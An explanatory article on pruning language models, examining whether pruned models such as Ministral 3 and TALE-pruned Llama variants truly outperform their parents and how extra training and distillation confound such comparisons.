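# Can a pruned language model outperform the model it was cut from, and what would that say about over-parameterisation?

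## What pruning removes, and which model counts as the original

Pruning removes parts of a trained neural network, usually to reduce the memory and computation it needs. In a language model, these parts range from single parameters to whole layers, and engineers commonly train the smaller model further after the cut. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the French company Mistral AI cut a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion parameters and trained the result. The smaller model then scored 67.6% on the mathematics benchmark MATH, against 55.8% for the larger model. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the larger model scored higher, 79.3% to 74.9%.

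A model is over-parameterised if it is larger than some stated purpose requires. Whether results like the first support that conclusion about the parent, the trained model that was pruned, depends on what the engineers removed and which model they compared the pruned one with.

### Weights, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all its parameters are weights, which are numbers stored in matrices. Each weight multiplies one element of an input vector, and the product is added to one element of an output vector. In a transformer, the standard design, these matrices are arranged in a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block, whose parallel "heads" move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms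 each position separately. The elements of the vectors are called channels. Llama 3.1 8B, which is often pruned in experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 channels, which its feed-forward blocks widen to 14,336.

A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes an increment and adds it, so the vector, known as the residual stream, is a running sum. If xₙ is the input to layer n and θₙ stands for that layer's weights, then

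xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + f(xₙ, θₙ),

and the final output is x₀ + f(x₀, θ₀) + f(x₁, θ₁) + … , with one term per layer. Deleting a layer deletes one term and leaves a path for everything else. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) removes layers in just this way, by setting the added value to zero.

However, the terms are not independent, because each layer computes its increment from the sum so far. Deleting a layer therefore gives later layers different inputs from those they had in training. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) points out that this mismatch should generally be very damaging. It does little harm only where the vector changes slowly from layer to layer, so that it is nearly the same before and after the deleted layer.

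A trained network often works nearly as well after one of its layers is removed. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) deleted single blocks from a trained image classifier and saw no noticeable change for most of them, while a comparable network without residual connections had no such resilience. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the test on transformers and found that only the first layer was crucial. The reason is less certain. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) offers the hypothesis that training builds many fairly shallow sub-networks in parallel, none of which depends heavily on a single path.

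### Experts

Many recent models replace the feed-forward block with a mixture-of-experts layer, which holds a set of parallel feed-forward networks, the experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Only the few top-scoring experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by a gate value from the router. All the experts occupy memory even though few run at once, which gives engineers a reason to remove some. Uneven usage also gives them an opportunity to do so. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) notes that usage stays highly uneven across experts, although standard training includes a term that pushes towards balance.

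Removing an expert affects only the tokens that the router would have sent to it, and for those the next-best expert takes its place. Some engineers instead merge experts, averaging two into one. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, argue that merging does a different kind of damage because it fixes the proportion in which the two experts are mixed, which the router could previously vary from token to token. In their simplified analysis, the resulting error grows with the variance of the old proportion and with the distance between the experts' outputs, and no choice of average removes it. The merged expert is a component that the parent never had, whereas every expert in a pruned model is one of the parent's own.

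### Unstructured and structured pruning

Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves the model's shape unchanged. Structured pruning removes whole layers, channels, attention heads or experts, and the result is an ordinary, smaller model. In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds to Llama 3.1 8B at a nominal ratio of 50%. Each of the cuts below leaves about 4.5 billion non-zero parameters.

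| Cut | Layers | Channels | Feed-forward width | Weights at zero | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent) | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | none | 1.0× |
| Whole layers | 16 | 4,096 | 14,336 | none | 1.9× |
| Channels | 32 | 3,072 | 9,216 | none | 1.4× |
| Single weights | 32 | 4,096 | 14,336 | half | 1.0× |

The last row shows why companies that sell small models favour structured pruning. A zero still occupies its place in the matrix, and ordinary hardware multiplies by it like any other number, so a model with half its weights at zero may match its parent's performance without running faster or using less memory. A compromise called 2:4 sparsity keeps at most two non-zero weights in every run of four, a pattern that some NVIDIA chips can exploit. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, measured a speedup of about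 1.6 times on the affected matrix multiplications but only 1.24 times for a whole 7-billion-parameter model. Finer cuts do, however, preserve more of the parent's performance at the same pruning ratio.

### Choosing what to cut

The simplest pruning rule ranks weights by size and zeroes the smallest. It has worked well on small networks but poorly on large language models. When Sun and colleagues zeroed half the weights of LLaMA-7B this way, its perplexity on held-out text (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 5.68 to 17.29. The rule does poorly because it ignores the inputs that the weights multiply. In models above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few input channels carry values about 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight on one of those channels can matter more than a large weight elsewhere.

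Their alternative, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the norm of its input:

score = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

Here Wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting input j to output i, and ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over a sample of text. The score is the size of the change in that output, across the sample, if that weight alone is set to zero. If two weights feed the same output, a weight of 0.9 whose input has norm 0.1 scores 0.09, and a weight of 0.1 whose input has norm 5 scores 0.5. Ranking by size would cut the 0.1, but Wanda cuts the 0.9. Wanda ranks each weight only against the others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its weights.

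When thousands of weights are removed at once, their effects can add up or cancel, and Wanda doesn't account for this. SparseGPT, an older method that needs more computation, accounts for correlations between inputs and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. On LLaMA-7B at 50% sparsity, the extra computation barely helped. Perplexity was 7.22 with SparseGPT and 7.26 with Wanda, both worse than the unpruned model's 5.68.

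Larger units need a score for the whole group, and many methods use the norm of its activations, the values it produces while the model reads sample text. NVIDIA's Minitron method, described in *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), keeps the channels with the largest activations. Liu and colleagues rank layers by the norm of a layer's output divided by the norm of its input. Lasby and colleagues score each expert by multiplying its gate value by the norm of its output, then averaging over only the tokens that the router sent to it. A competing score sums the norms over tokens and so favours experts in frequent use, whereas averaging can keep an expert that seldom runs but contributes heavily when it does.

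A more direct test is to remove part of a model and measure the damage. Sreenivas and colleagues did this with the layers of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the best choice of layers depended on the measure. Removing 16 scattered layers, picked for their small individual effect, could give a better prediction loss than removing 16 consecutive ones. But on WinoGrande, a benchmark with two options per question, the model scored 0.5, which is chance, without the scattered layers and 0.595 without layers 16 to 31. They used the WinoGrande result to choose which layers to remove, and WinoGrande is also one of the tests they report for the finished model, so that score is not wholly independent of the choice.

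Every score here except weight size requires calibration data, a sample of text used to choose which parts to remove. The samples are small, with 128 sequences of web text for Wanda and 1,024 samples for Minitron. Wanda still reaches a perplexity of 7.66 with a single sequence. The sample's content is a bigger concern than its length, because an expert that the sample never activates will be scored as useless even if it matters for other text. Some methods exploit this. In the comparison in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), one expert-pruning method calibrates on general text and code, and another on the domain where the model will be used. *AIMER* (2026) proposes a score that needs no calibration, but notes that most methods for pruning or merging experts still rely on calibration statistics.

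Calibration only ranks the parts. Any training after the cut is recovery training, which some companies call healing. It is often distillation, in which the pruned model learns to reproduce another model's output probabilities.

Quantisation is a separate operation that keeps every weight but stores each one in fewer bits. It is often combined with pruning, since halving the parameters of a 16-bit model and storing the rest in 4 bits reduces memory to roughly an eighth of the original. In *Quantization-Aware Healing*, Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) compressed OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to 60 billion parameters with a proprietary method, retrained it, and then converted it to 4 bits with a further round of training. The final model's scores reflect all of these steps.

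### Four comparisons behind one claim

In a claim that a pruned model "beats the original", "the original" can mean the parent model as released, the parent after the same further training as the pruned model, an earlier version of the pruned model, or an unrelated model of the same size.

Sreenivas and colleagues pruned Mistral NeMo 12B to 8 billion parameters and trained the result on 380 billion tokens. They lacked Mistral's training data, so they used NVIDIA's, and first trained the parent on about 100 billion tokens of it to make it a better teacher. They report figures for the parent before and after this extra training. The table lists the six of their nine benchmarks on which the pruned model beats at least one version of the parent.

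| Benchmark | Parent as released | Parent after further training | Pruned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 69.0 | 70.1 | 69.5 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 42.6 | 47.9 | 43.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.4 | 55.7 | 58.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 23.8 | 23.8 | 36.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 65.1 | 62.3 | 64.4 |
| XL-Sum (summaries) | 33.4 | 31.9 | 32.0 |

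If a pruned model beats its released parent on a task, someone who uses the parent for that task could switch to the smaller model. But the cause of the win is hard to identify, because the pruned model has had training that the parent has not. On MMLU and MBPP, the pruned model's lead disappears once the parent is trained on some of the same data. Mistral's result on MATH is also a lead over a released parent, so its cause is unclear for the same reason.

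Giving the parent the same later training as the pruned model comes much closer to isolating the effect of the cut. Here the training differed, because the pruned model received nearly four times as many tokens and learned by distillation. The new data also made the parent worse on ARC-Challenge and XL-Sum, so the pruned model beats the further-trained parent on both benchmarks but does not beat the released version on either. Sreenivas and colleagues think the dataset probably influenced the gains on GSM8K and HumanEval.

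Flouro and Chadwick (2026) ran a better-matched control in *Post-Training Probability Manifold Correction via Structured SVD Pruning and Self-Referential Distillation*. They compressed the feed-forward matrices of Qwen3-0.6B by lowering their rank, a close relative of pruning that replaces a matrix with a product of smaller ones. They then applied the same distillation procedure to the compressed model and to the intact parent. The parent's perplexity was 35.87 as released and 21.80 after distillation, while the compressed model reached 21.06 with 15% of its feed-forward parameters removed. Distillation alone therefore gave the parent 14.07 of the 14.81 points by which the compressed model beat the released parent. With 35% removed, the compressed model reached 24.92, which is far better than the released parent but clearly worse than the distilled one, so whether it outperformed the original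 depends on which version of the parent counts as the original.

When the "original" is an earlier version of the pruned model, outperforming it shows only that a later stage of processing helped. Ryskulov and colleagues report that their 4-bit model matches or beats its source on seven of nine benchmarks. That source is the 16-bit, 60-billion-parameter model from the previous step, and the 4-bit model had an extra round of distillation from the 120-billion-parameter parent. The 4-bit model scores about the same as the parent on one coding benchmark (66.5 to 66.0), but 4.2 points lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 7.3 points lower on a test of long documents. Every figure comes from a single run. The researchers do not present the result as evidence that compression improves a model, though it is easy to misread that way.

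A buyer with limited memory would naturally compare a pruned model with an unrelated model of the same size. Liu and colleagues compared their 14-billion-parameter model with Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B. Theirs scored higher on MATH (67.6 to 62.0) and lower on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU (82.0 to 83.7). The two models differ in their training data and in much else, so neither result helps show whether the 24-billion-parameter parent had more parameters than it needed. The amounts of training are also hard to compare. Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and the Ministral models on one to three trillion, but the Ministral figure excludes the tokens Mistral used to train the parent.

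## The view that removing parts can itself improve a model

The best evidence that pruning can itself improve a model comes from experiments in which engineers remove part of a model and do no further training. The remaining weights have the same values as in the parent, so any gain in score must come either from the absence of the removed part or from the way the test turns the model's output into a score.

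### Removing layers by trial and error

Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *TELL-TALE*, describe a method called TALE (task-aware layer elimination), which searches for layers that a model does better without. The search uses validation questions from a single benchmark and runs as follows:

1. Remove one layer, measure the remaining model's accuracy on the validation questions, and put the layer back. Do this for every layer.
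2. Permanently remove the layer whose absence gave the highest accuracy.
3. Return to step 1 with the smaller model. Stop when even the best removal would take accuracy more than 8% below the parent's.

The researchers then report the most accurate model the search passed through. The search is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders a removal. Removing three layers from a 32-layer model therefore takes 32 + 31 + 30 = 93 evaluations, whereas testing every possible set of three would take 4,960. However, a greedy search can miss a set of layers whose removal improves the model only if all of them are removed.

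Most pruning scores, including Wanda's, estimate the size of a part's effect but not whether that effect is good or bad. They can therefore identify parts that do little, but not parts that make the model worse. TALE can find both because it measures accuracy directly.

Naim and colleagues tested instruction-tuned models on nine benchmarks, with 500 to 1,500 validation questions per benchmark. The prompts contained instructions but no worked examples. When they varied the number of validation questions for two models on three tasks, the search chose the same layers with 500 questions as with 1,000 in all six cases. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after the cut, with the number of removed layers in brackets.

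| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Lucie 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science) | 89.0 → 90.4 (5) | 90.0 → 93.2 (3) | 83.8 → 85.6 (5) | 74.4 → 75.8 (6) |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 79.4 → 80.6 (4) | 86.6 → 92.0 (2) | 76.2 → 79.1 (6) | 46.0 → 51.5 (7) |
| BoolQ (true or false, from a passage) | 85.4 → 85.9 (3) | 81.9 → 83.9 (4) | 81.3 → 84.4 (4) | 53.0 → 74.0 (5) |
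| MMLU | 48.8 → 53.8 (1) | 68.1 → 71.0 (5) | 39.4 → 40.8 (2) | 13.0 → 54.0 (8) |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.9 → 73.8 (3) | 80.3 → 84.4 (2) | 61.0 → 64.4 (4) | 54.2 → 68.6 (3) |
| WinoGrande | 53.8 → 54.1 (4) | 62.0 → 67.3 (3) | 53.2 → 54.3 (10) | 51.6 → 53.1 (5) |
| BIG-Bench (true or false, logic) | 77.2 → 85.6 (5) | 79.2 → 81.6 (6) | 70.4 → 75.4 (9) | 67.4 → 75.0 (9) |
| GSM8K-Hard (longer GSM8K problems) | 39.0 → 59.0 (1) | 43.8 → 61.8 (2) | 24.0 → 33.0 (2) | 32.0 → 39.0 (1) |
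| MATH500 | 25.4 → 28.2 (2) | 31.0 → 38.2 (2) | 19.0 → 28.0 (1) | 21.0 → 26.1 (2) |

Accuracy rose in all 36 cases. Many of the gains are small, but removing only the third layer of Llama 3.1 8B raised its score on GSM8K-Hard from 39% to 59%. The largest gain, Lucie's on MMLU, is less impressive because the unpruned model scored only 13%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the unpruned model was probably failing to answer in the required form.

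These results would mean much less if the final scores came from the same questions that guided the search. Naim and colleagues write that they chose layers on a "held-out optimization split", and they repeated the experiments with a different split between training and test questions. Both statements imply a separate test set, although the paper does not explicitly describe one. In the repeat, Llama's score on GSM8K-Hard rose from 15.1% to 37.1%. The gain was at least 20 points under both splits, even though the parent's score differed greatly between them. Many of the GSM8K-Hard scores in the repeat are exact multiples of 1/89 (37.08% is 33 out of 89), which suggests a test set of only 89 questions. Luck is unlikely to explain about 20 extra correct answers out of 89, but it could easily explain one or two.

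Relative percentages can make the smaller gains look large. In the repeat, Mistral 7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 8% to 16%, which Naim and colleagues list as a 100% improvement. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026), which also tests models with layers removed, warns that large percentage changes from a starting accuracy of 10% or less reflect sampling noise.

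Llama may already have been able to solve many of the GSM8K-Hard problems before the cut. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the intact model scored 60.67%, and no removal improved on that. This score is 54 out of 89, so it probably comes from the same questions on which the intact model scored 15.1% without examples and the pruned model 37.1%. If so, the examples raised the score about twice as much as the cut did, without changing any weights. The cut seems to have made an existing ability easier to use. Part of the effect may also come from the mathematics tests' 200-token output limit, which would have stopped longer solutions before they reached a final answer.

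In some cases, removing layers still helps when the model is given worked examples. With eight examples, removing one layer raised Llama's score on MATH500 from 44% to 49%. With five examples, removing five layers raised its score on BIG-Bench from 70.0% to 83.6%.

### Which layers a task can do without

The layers that TALE removes depend on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B it removed layer 3 for GSM8K-Hard and layers 11 and 22 for MATH500, but layers 19, 20, 21, 29 and 32 for ARC-Easy. In general, removing one to three early or middle layers improved results on mathematics, and removing later layers improved results on tasks that rely on knowledge.

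The method grew out of an observation about intermediate layers. To read an answer from the middle of the network, Naim and colleagues take the residual stream after layer k and apply the matrix that normally follows the last layer:

ŷ⁽ᵏ⁾ = softmax(W_out x⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the vector at the last position in the text, W_out converts it into one score per token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For many tasks, some intermediate layer gave more accurate answers than the last one, which means the layers after it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

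Methods that choose layers with less computation did not produce the same gains. A common rule removes the layers whose output is most similar to their input, on the assumption that they do the least. When Naim and colleagues used this rule to guide their search on ARC-Easy, the search removed two layers of Llama and accuracy fell from 79.5% to 58.5%. They also adapted two existing methods, SLEB and BlockPruner, to use the same validation questions and accuracy measure as TALE. On ARC-Easy these reached 61.0% and 64.6%, against 76.7% for TALE. A likely reason is that a layer can leave a vector almost unchanged and still make the small adjustment that determines which of two answers the model gives.

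Naim and colleagues say that perplexity is as poor a guide as similarity. However, they support this claim with perplexities, not task accuracies, so their evidence against perplexity is weaker than their evidence against similarity.

### Removing weak components from a matrix

Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, had earlier found a similar effect inside single matrices. Their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), replaces one weight matrix with a simpler approximation. It relies on singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of terms:

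W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one pattern in the input, vᵢ, and adds one pattern to the output, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. LASER keeps the k strongest terms and drops the others, which gives the closest approximation with that many terms. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) consists of a term of strength 4, which responds to the sum of the two inputs, and a term of strength 2, which responds to their difference. Dropping the weaker term leaves a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), so the output no longer depends on the difference.

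A LASER cut involves three choices: the type of matrix, the layer, and the fraction of terms to keep. Sharma and colleagues searched over these choices with 20% of each dataset and reported scores on the other 80%. Their main test case was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on CounterFact, a set of questions about facts such as a person's mother tongue. Simplifying one matrix raised its accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. Llama 2 7B gained much less on the same questions, from 35.6% to 37.6%. Across three models and eight datasets, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases.

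The gains came mainly from simplifying the feed-forward matrices in later layers, where the best cut often removed most of the terms. Simplifying the early feed-forward matrices hurt performance, and simplifying the attention matrices made little difference.

Two further results suggest that the cut improves the model rather than just changing which questions it gets right. As Sharma and colleagues removed more terms, GPT-J kept its existing correct answers and added new ones. Its answers also became more consistent. Among the facts it already got right, the share it got right under every paraphrase of the question rose by about 25 percentage points.

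The cut also made GPT-J slightly worse at the general task of predicting text. Its perplexity on its own training data rose from 4.8 to as much as 5.0. In six of the 24 cases, accuracy rose but the loss got worse. Accuracy depends only on whether the model ranks the right answer first, while the loss depends on how much probability it gives that answer, so one can improve while the other gets worse.

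### Keeping only the parts that a task uses

Chantless, a method from the company Deus Experiments, starts with a task and looks for the parts of a model worth keeping, whereas TALE and LASER start with the whole model and look for something to remove. Deus Experiments' *How do models lose weight without crying?* reports that a version of Qwen3.8-27B made this way solved 77.8% of tasks at the first attempt on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well AI agents carry out work in a computer terminal. The full model solved 74.7%. The company says the method requires no training.

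The developers choose the parts by running queries from the target task through the unchanged model and recording which parts contribute most. They then try combinations that keep the strongest contributors in full, keep the middling ones in part and drop the rest. The method also stores different weights at different precisions, so it combines pruning with quantisation.

The final file is 19.6 GB, 35.87% of the size of the 16-bit original, or an average of 5.7 bits per original weight. Quantisation alone could produce a file this small, so the file size does not show how much of the network was removed. The two scores also do not show whether the removal or the change in precision produced the gain.

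The lead also amounts to only about three tasks if Terminal-Bench 2.1 has as many tasks as version 2.0, which has 89 according to *TB2 evaluation progress* (2026), a public record of test runs. The published score of 77.8% would then have to be an average over several runs, because a single run could give 77.5% or 78.7% but nothing in between. Four runs would fit both models' scores, with 277 successes out of 356 for the pruned model and 266 for the full one.

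Deus Experiments also reports that the smaller model preserves 97.13% of its parent's correct answers in function calling and 99.76% in detecting AI-written text. This measure cannot show an improvement over the parent because it cannot exceed 100%.

### Why removal might help

The simplest explanation is that some layers do harm. Naim and colleagues looked for such layers by estimating how much information about the correct answer each layer's output contains. They used mutual information,

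I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the layer's output X is known. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large model, so they trained a small classifier to read the answer from each layer and used its performance as an approximation. The estimate dropped sharply at several layers. Removing the layers that TALE had chosen raised it at the layer that followed.

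This fits the idea of harmful layers only loosely. TALE removes only some of the layers at which the estimate drops, and when the researchers removed all of them, the model performed very poorly. Such a layer may be rearranging information into a form that later layers can use but the classifier cannot.

A gain from deleting a layer does not prove that the layer was harmful, because extra computation can also raise a score. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that running a block of middle layers in Qwen3-8B twice, with no retraining, improved accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro. Skipping layers near the end made little difference. Perhaps the parent's sequence of layers is not the best one for every task, and several different changes to it can help.

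Sharma and colleagues propose a more specific explanation, which is that the weak components of a matrix add noise. They examined questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after the cut. Before the cut, it had often replied with a common word such as "the" or "of". When they did the reverse of LASER and kept only the weak components, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language for a question about someone's mother tongue. They hypothesise that the strong and weak components produce different answers, and that the conflict between them results in a generic answer.

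GPT-J mostly recovered facts that appear rarely in its training data, as one would expect if noise can mask only weakly stored facts. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) confirms the shift from generic words to correct answers and studies how it arises during training. But Sharma and colleagues say they do not know why the weak components collect wrong answers, or why this happens particularly in the later feed-forward layers.

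*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of removing attention layers, suggests that pruning makes a model rely less on both noisy and informative features, in proportions that vary by layer. If so, under the noise explanation, a cut would help only where it removes more noise than information.

A third possibility is that pruning specialises the model. A general model has to write code, recall facts and hold conversations, and a layer that helps with one of these may interfere with another. Removing that layer would then improve the model at one task at the expense of others. TALE removes different layers for mathematics than for science questions, which supports this explanation.

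However, specialisation cannot be the whole explanation. Naim and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch only to infer a linear function from examples in the prompt. Several of its layers were still unnecessary, and some made its predictions worse, even though the model had no other tasks for those layers to serve. The researchers also suggest that the amount of training matters. Lucie, which gained the most from TALE, was trained on 3 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama, and may have been further from the best performance its design allows.

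### Pruning as regularisation

The oldest explanation is that pruning acts as regularisation, limiting a model's freedom so that it learns general patterns instead of quirks of its training data. The idea goes back at least to Optimal Brain Damage, the pruning method that LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1990. Regularisation takes effect as a model learns, so it cannot easily explain a gain that appears as soon as a layer is removed. Consistent with this, Sharma and colleagues report that Jin and co-authors found in 2022 that pruning improved generalisation only after they had retrained the remaining weights.

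Naim and colleagues suggest that TALE has a regularising effect when fine-tuning follows it. They fine-tuned both the intact Llama model and the pruned versions on individual tasks, and in some runs applied TALE after fine-tuning instead of before.

| Task | Parent | Pruned | Parent, fine-tuned | Pruned, then fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 53.8 | 56.7 | 85.0 | 87.1 | 86.7 |
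| MMLU | 54.9 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.2 | 75.3 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 15.1 | 37.1 | 42.7 | 54.0 | 50.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the pruned model outperformed its parent on all four tasks. Fine-tuning both models erased that lead on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that training gave the parent the same gains there as pruning had. On GSM8K-Hard the lead shrank from 22 points to 11. The pruned model kept most of its lead only on WinoGrande, about 2 points out of 3. If pruning mainly helped the model to learn better, its lead should have grown during fine-tuning, but it did not grow on any of these tasks.

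The last column is better evidence that removal itself helps. Applying TALE to the fine-tuned parent raised its score on every task, by 0.6 points on MMLU and by 8.2 on GSM8K-Hard. Even a model fine-tuned for one task can do better without some of its layers.

Compresso is a mixed case, because it prunes and trains at the same time. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Compresso*, cut LLaMA-7B to 5.4 billion parameters and report that the smaller model beat the original by 2.62% on reading comprehension. Their method attaches a switch, or mask, to each attention head, feed-forward channel and residual-stream channel. Training then decides which switches to turn off, subject to a target size. The original weights stay fixed, but the method adds a small trainable correction to each matrix, a technique known as LoRA:

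h = Z₁ · (W₀x + BAx) · Z₂

W₀ is the original matrix, B and A are two thin matrices whose product is the correction, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the masks. The masks and corrections for the 7-billion-parameter model have 4.54 million trainable values in total.

For this training, Guo and colleagues used 52,000 examples of instructions and responses generated by GPT-4, because ordinary web text had given poor results on tasks without worked examples. They also wrote a prompt telling the model that it is being pruned and should adapt, and used it both during pruning and afterwards. They report that the prompt improved performance significantly.

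The 5.4-billion-parameter model is therefore smaller than the original LLaMA-7B, but it has also had instruction training and receives an extra prompt. Any of these differences could account for a 2.62% gain in reading comprehension. Compresso shows that a model can lose almost a quarter of its parameters during instruction training and still do well, but it is weak evidence that removing them caused the improvement.

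### What happens on other tasks

If researchers choose which parts to remove by the effect on a task, a gain on that task can show only that the model has become better suited to it. To find out whether the model is better in general, they have to test the same cut on tasks they didn't use to choose it.

LASER and Chantless offer little evidence of this kind. Sharma and colleagues chose a separate cut for each model and dataset, and perplexity, the general measure they report, became slightly worse. Deus Experiments presents Chantless as a way of extracting one capability from a model, and each of its published results is for a version made for a single capability. Compresso had a more general aim, and Guo and colleagues report that it preserved LLaMA-7B's performance on commonsense reasoning, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, but those scores, too, were measured after instruction training.

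Naim and colleagues tested this more directly on Llama 3.1 8B. They divided six tasks into a commonsense group and a reading group, and for each group they found the layers that TALE could remove in at least 75% of the tasks. They then removed all these layers at once: 19, 22, 23 and 27 for the commonsense tasks, and 18, 21, 22, 28 and 32 for the reading tasks. The table compares the results with those of the best cut for each task.

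| Task | Group | Parent | Best cut for this task | Shared cut for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Commonsense | 87.0 | 90.6 | 87.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | Commonsense | 75.9 | 78.6 | 75.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense | 72.2 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| WinoGrande | Commonsense | 54.2 | 56.7 | 50.6 |
| BoolQ | Reading | 85.0 | 86.2 | 85.5 |
| BIG-Bench | Reading | 75.2 | 83.6 | 67.2 |

Models pruned for a single task beat the parent every time. Models pruned for a group of tasks beat it on only two tasks, by less than a point each, and lost 7.5 points on CommonsenseQA and 8 on BIG-Bench. They did so even though the tasks in each group were related and most of them could do without each removed layer when TALE chose the other layers to remove. Less similar tasks conflict more. Removing layer 3 helps Llama with GSM8K-Hard, but removing early layers brings its accuracy on commonsense tasks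 close to zero.

A single cut may work for similar tasks. Naim and colleagues mention that Llama without layer 12 beats the full model on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH500. They propose using a mixture of tasks to search for cuts, but leave this for future work. Until such a search succeeds, anyone who wants TALE's gains on many different tasks has to keep all 32 layers in memory and skip different ones for each task.

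## The view that training after the cut produces the gain

TALE and LASER raise scores without further training, but companies usually train a pruned model on billions of tokens before releasing it. If the released model beats the original, the extra training may be the cause, and the cut itself may have lowered the score.

### Learning from the parent's probabilities

Companies usually use distillation for this training. In ordinary training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and its penalty depends only on the probability it gave the token that actually comes next. In distillation, the model being trained, called the student, learns to match all the probabilities that another model, the teacher, assigns at the same point. After pruning, the parent is usually the teacher and the pruned model is the student.

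The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) · log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Training averages this quantity over all positions in the text and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average. The quantity is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

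Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and, for simplicity, only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Contribution to the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) = 0.2355 |
| Sydney | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 × log(0.2/0.3) = −0.0811 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2) = −0.0693 |

With natural logarithms, the total is 0.0851. Ordinary training on this sentence would push the probability of "Canberra" towards 1 and treat the other two cities as wrong. Distillation pushes the student towards 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the student also learns that Sydney is the more likely mistake. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), a report on a pruned Polish model, recommends distillation because the full probabilities carry relations between tokens and degrees of confidence that the correct answer alone does not.

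Many versions of the formula include a temperature, a number that divides both models' raw scores before they become probabilities. A temperature of 2 would flatten the teacher's values above to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, giving unlikely tokens more influence. Ryskulov and colleagues leave the temperature at 1 and keep only the teacher's 100 highest-scoring tokens at each position to save storage.

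Researchers disagree about whether to drop the ordinary penalty. Mistral's *Ministral 3* found that using the KL divergence alone worked better than combining it with the ordinary penalty. *SlimQwen* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that adding the ordinary penalty raised a pruned model's MMLU score from 74.2 to 74.9 but lowered its GSM8K score from 84.3 to 83.0.

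A pruned model's win over its parent is harder to explain when the model was trained by distillation. Minimising the KL divergence trains the student only to match its teacher, and a perfect copy would get the same scores. A student can still beat its teacher on a particular test, because it copies imperfectly and only on the text in its training mixture. But a large lead suggests that something else contributed. The mixture may have concentrated on the tested skill, or the teacher may have been a better model than the parent in the comparison. Reinforcement learning can also take a student past its teacher, because it rewards good answers directly.

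### Separating the cut from the training

Companies that announce a win over the parent usually report this difference:

observed gain = score of the pruned model after training − score of the parent as released

The effect of pruning is a different quantity:

effect of pruning = score of the pruned model after training − score of the parent after the same training

Suppose a parent scores 60, its pruned and retrained version scores 66, and the parent would have reached 68 with the same training. The observed gain is 6 points, but the effect of pruning is −2. A fair comparison requires training both models with the same text, number of tokens, penalty and teacher. Companies have little commercial reason to run this test, because the parent is more expensive to train and the result would be an improved version of the model they were trying to replace.

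Flouro and Chadwick's small experiment is one of the few that comes close, and there distillation alone produced almost all of the gain.

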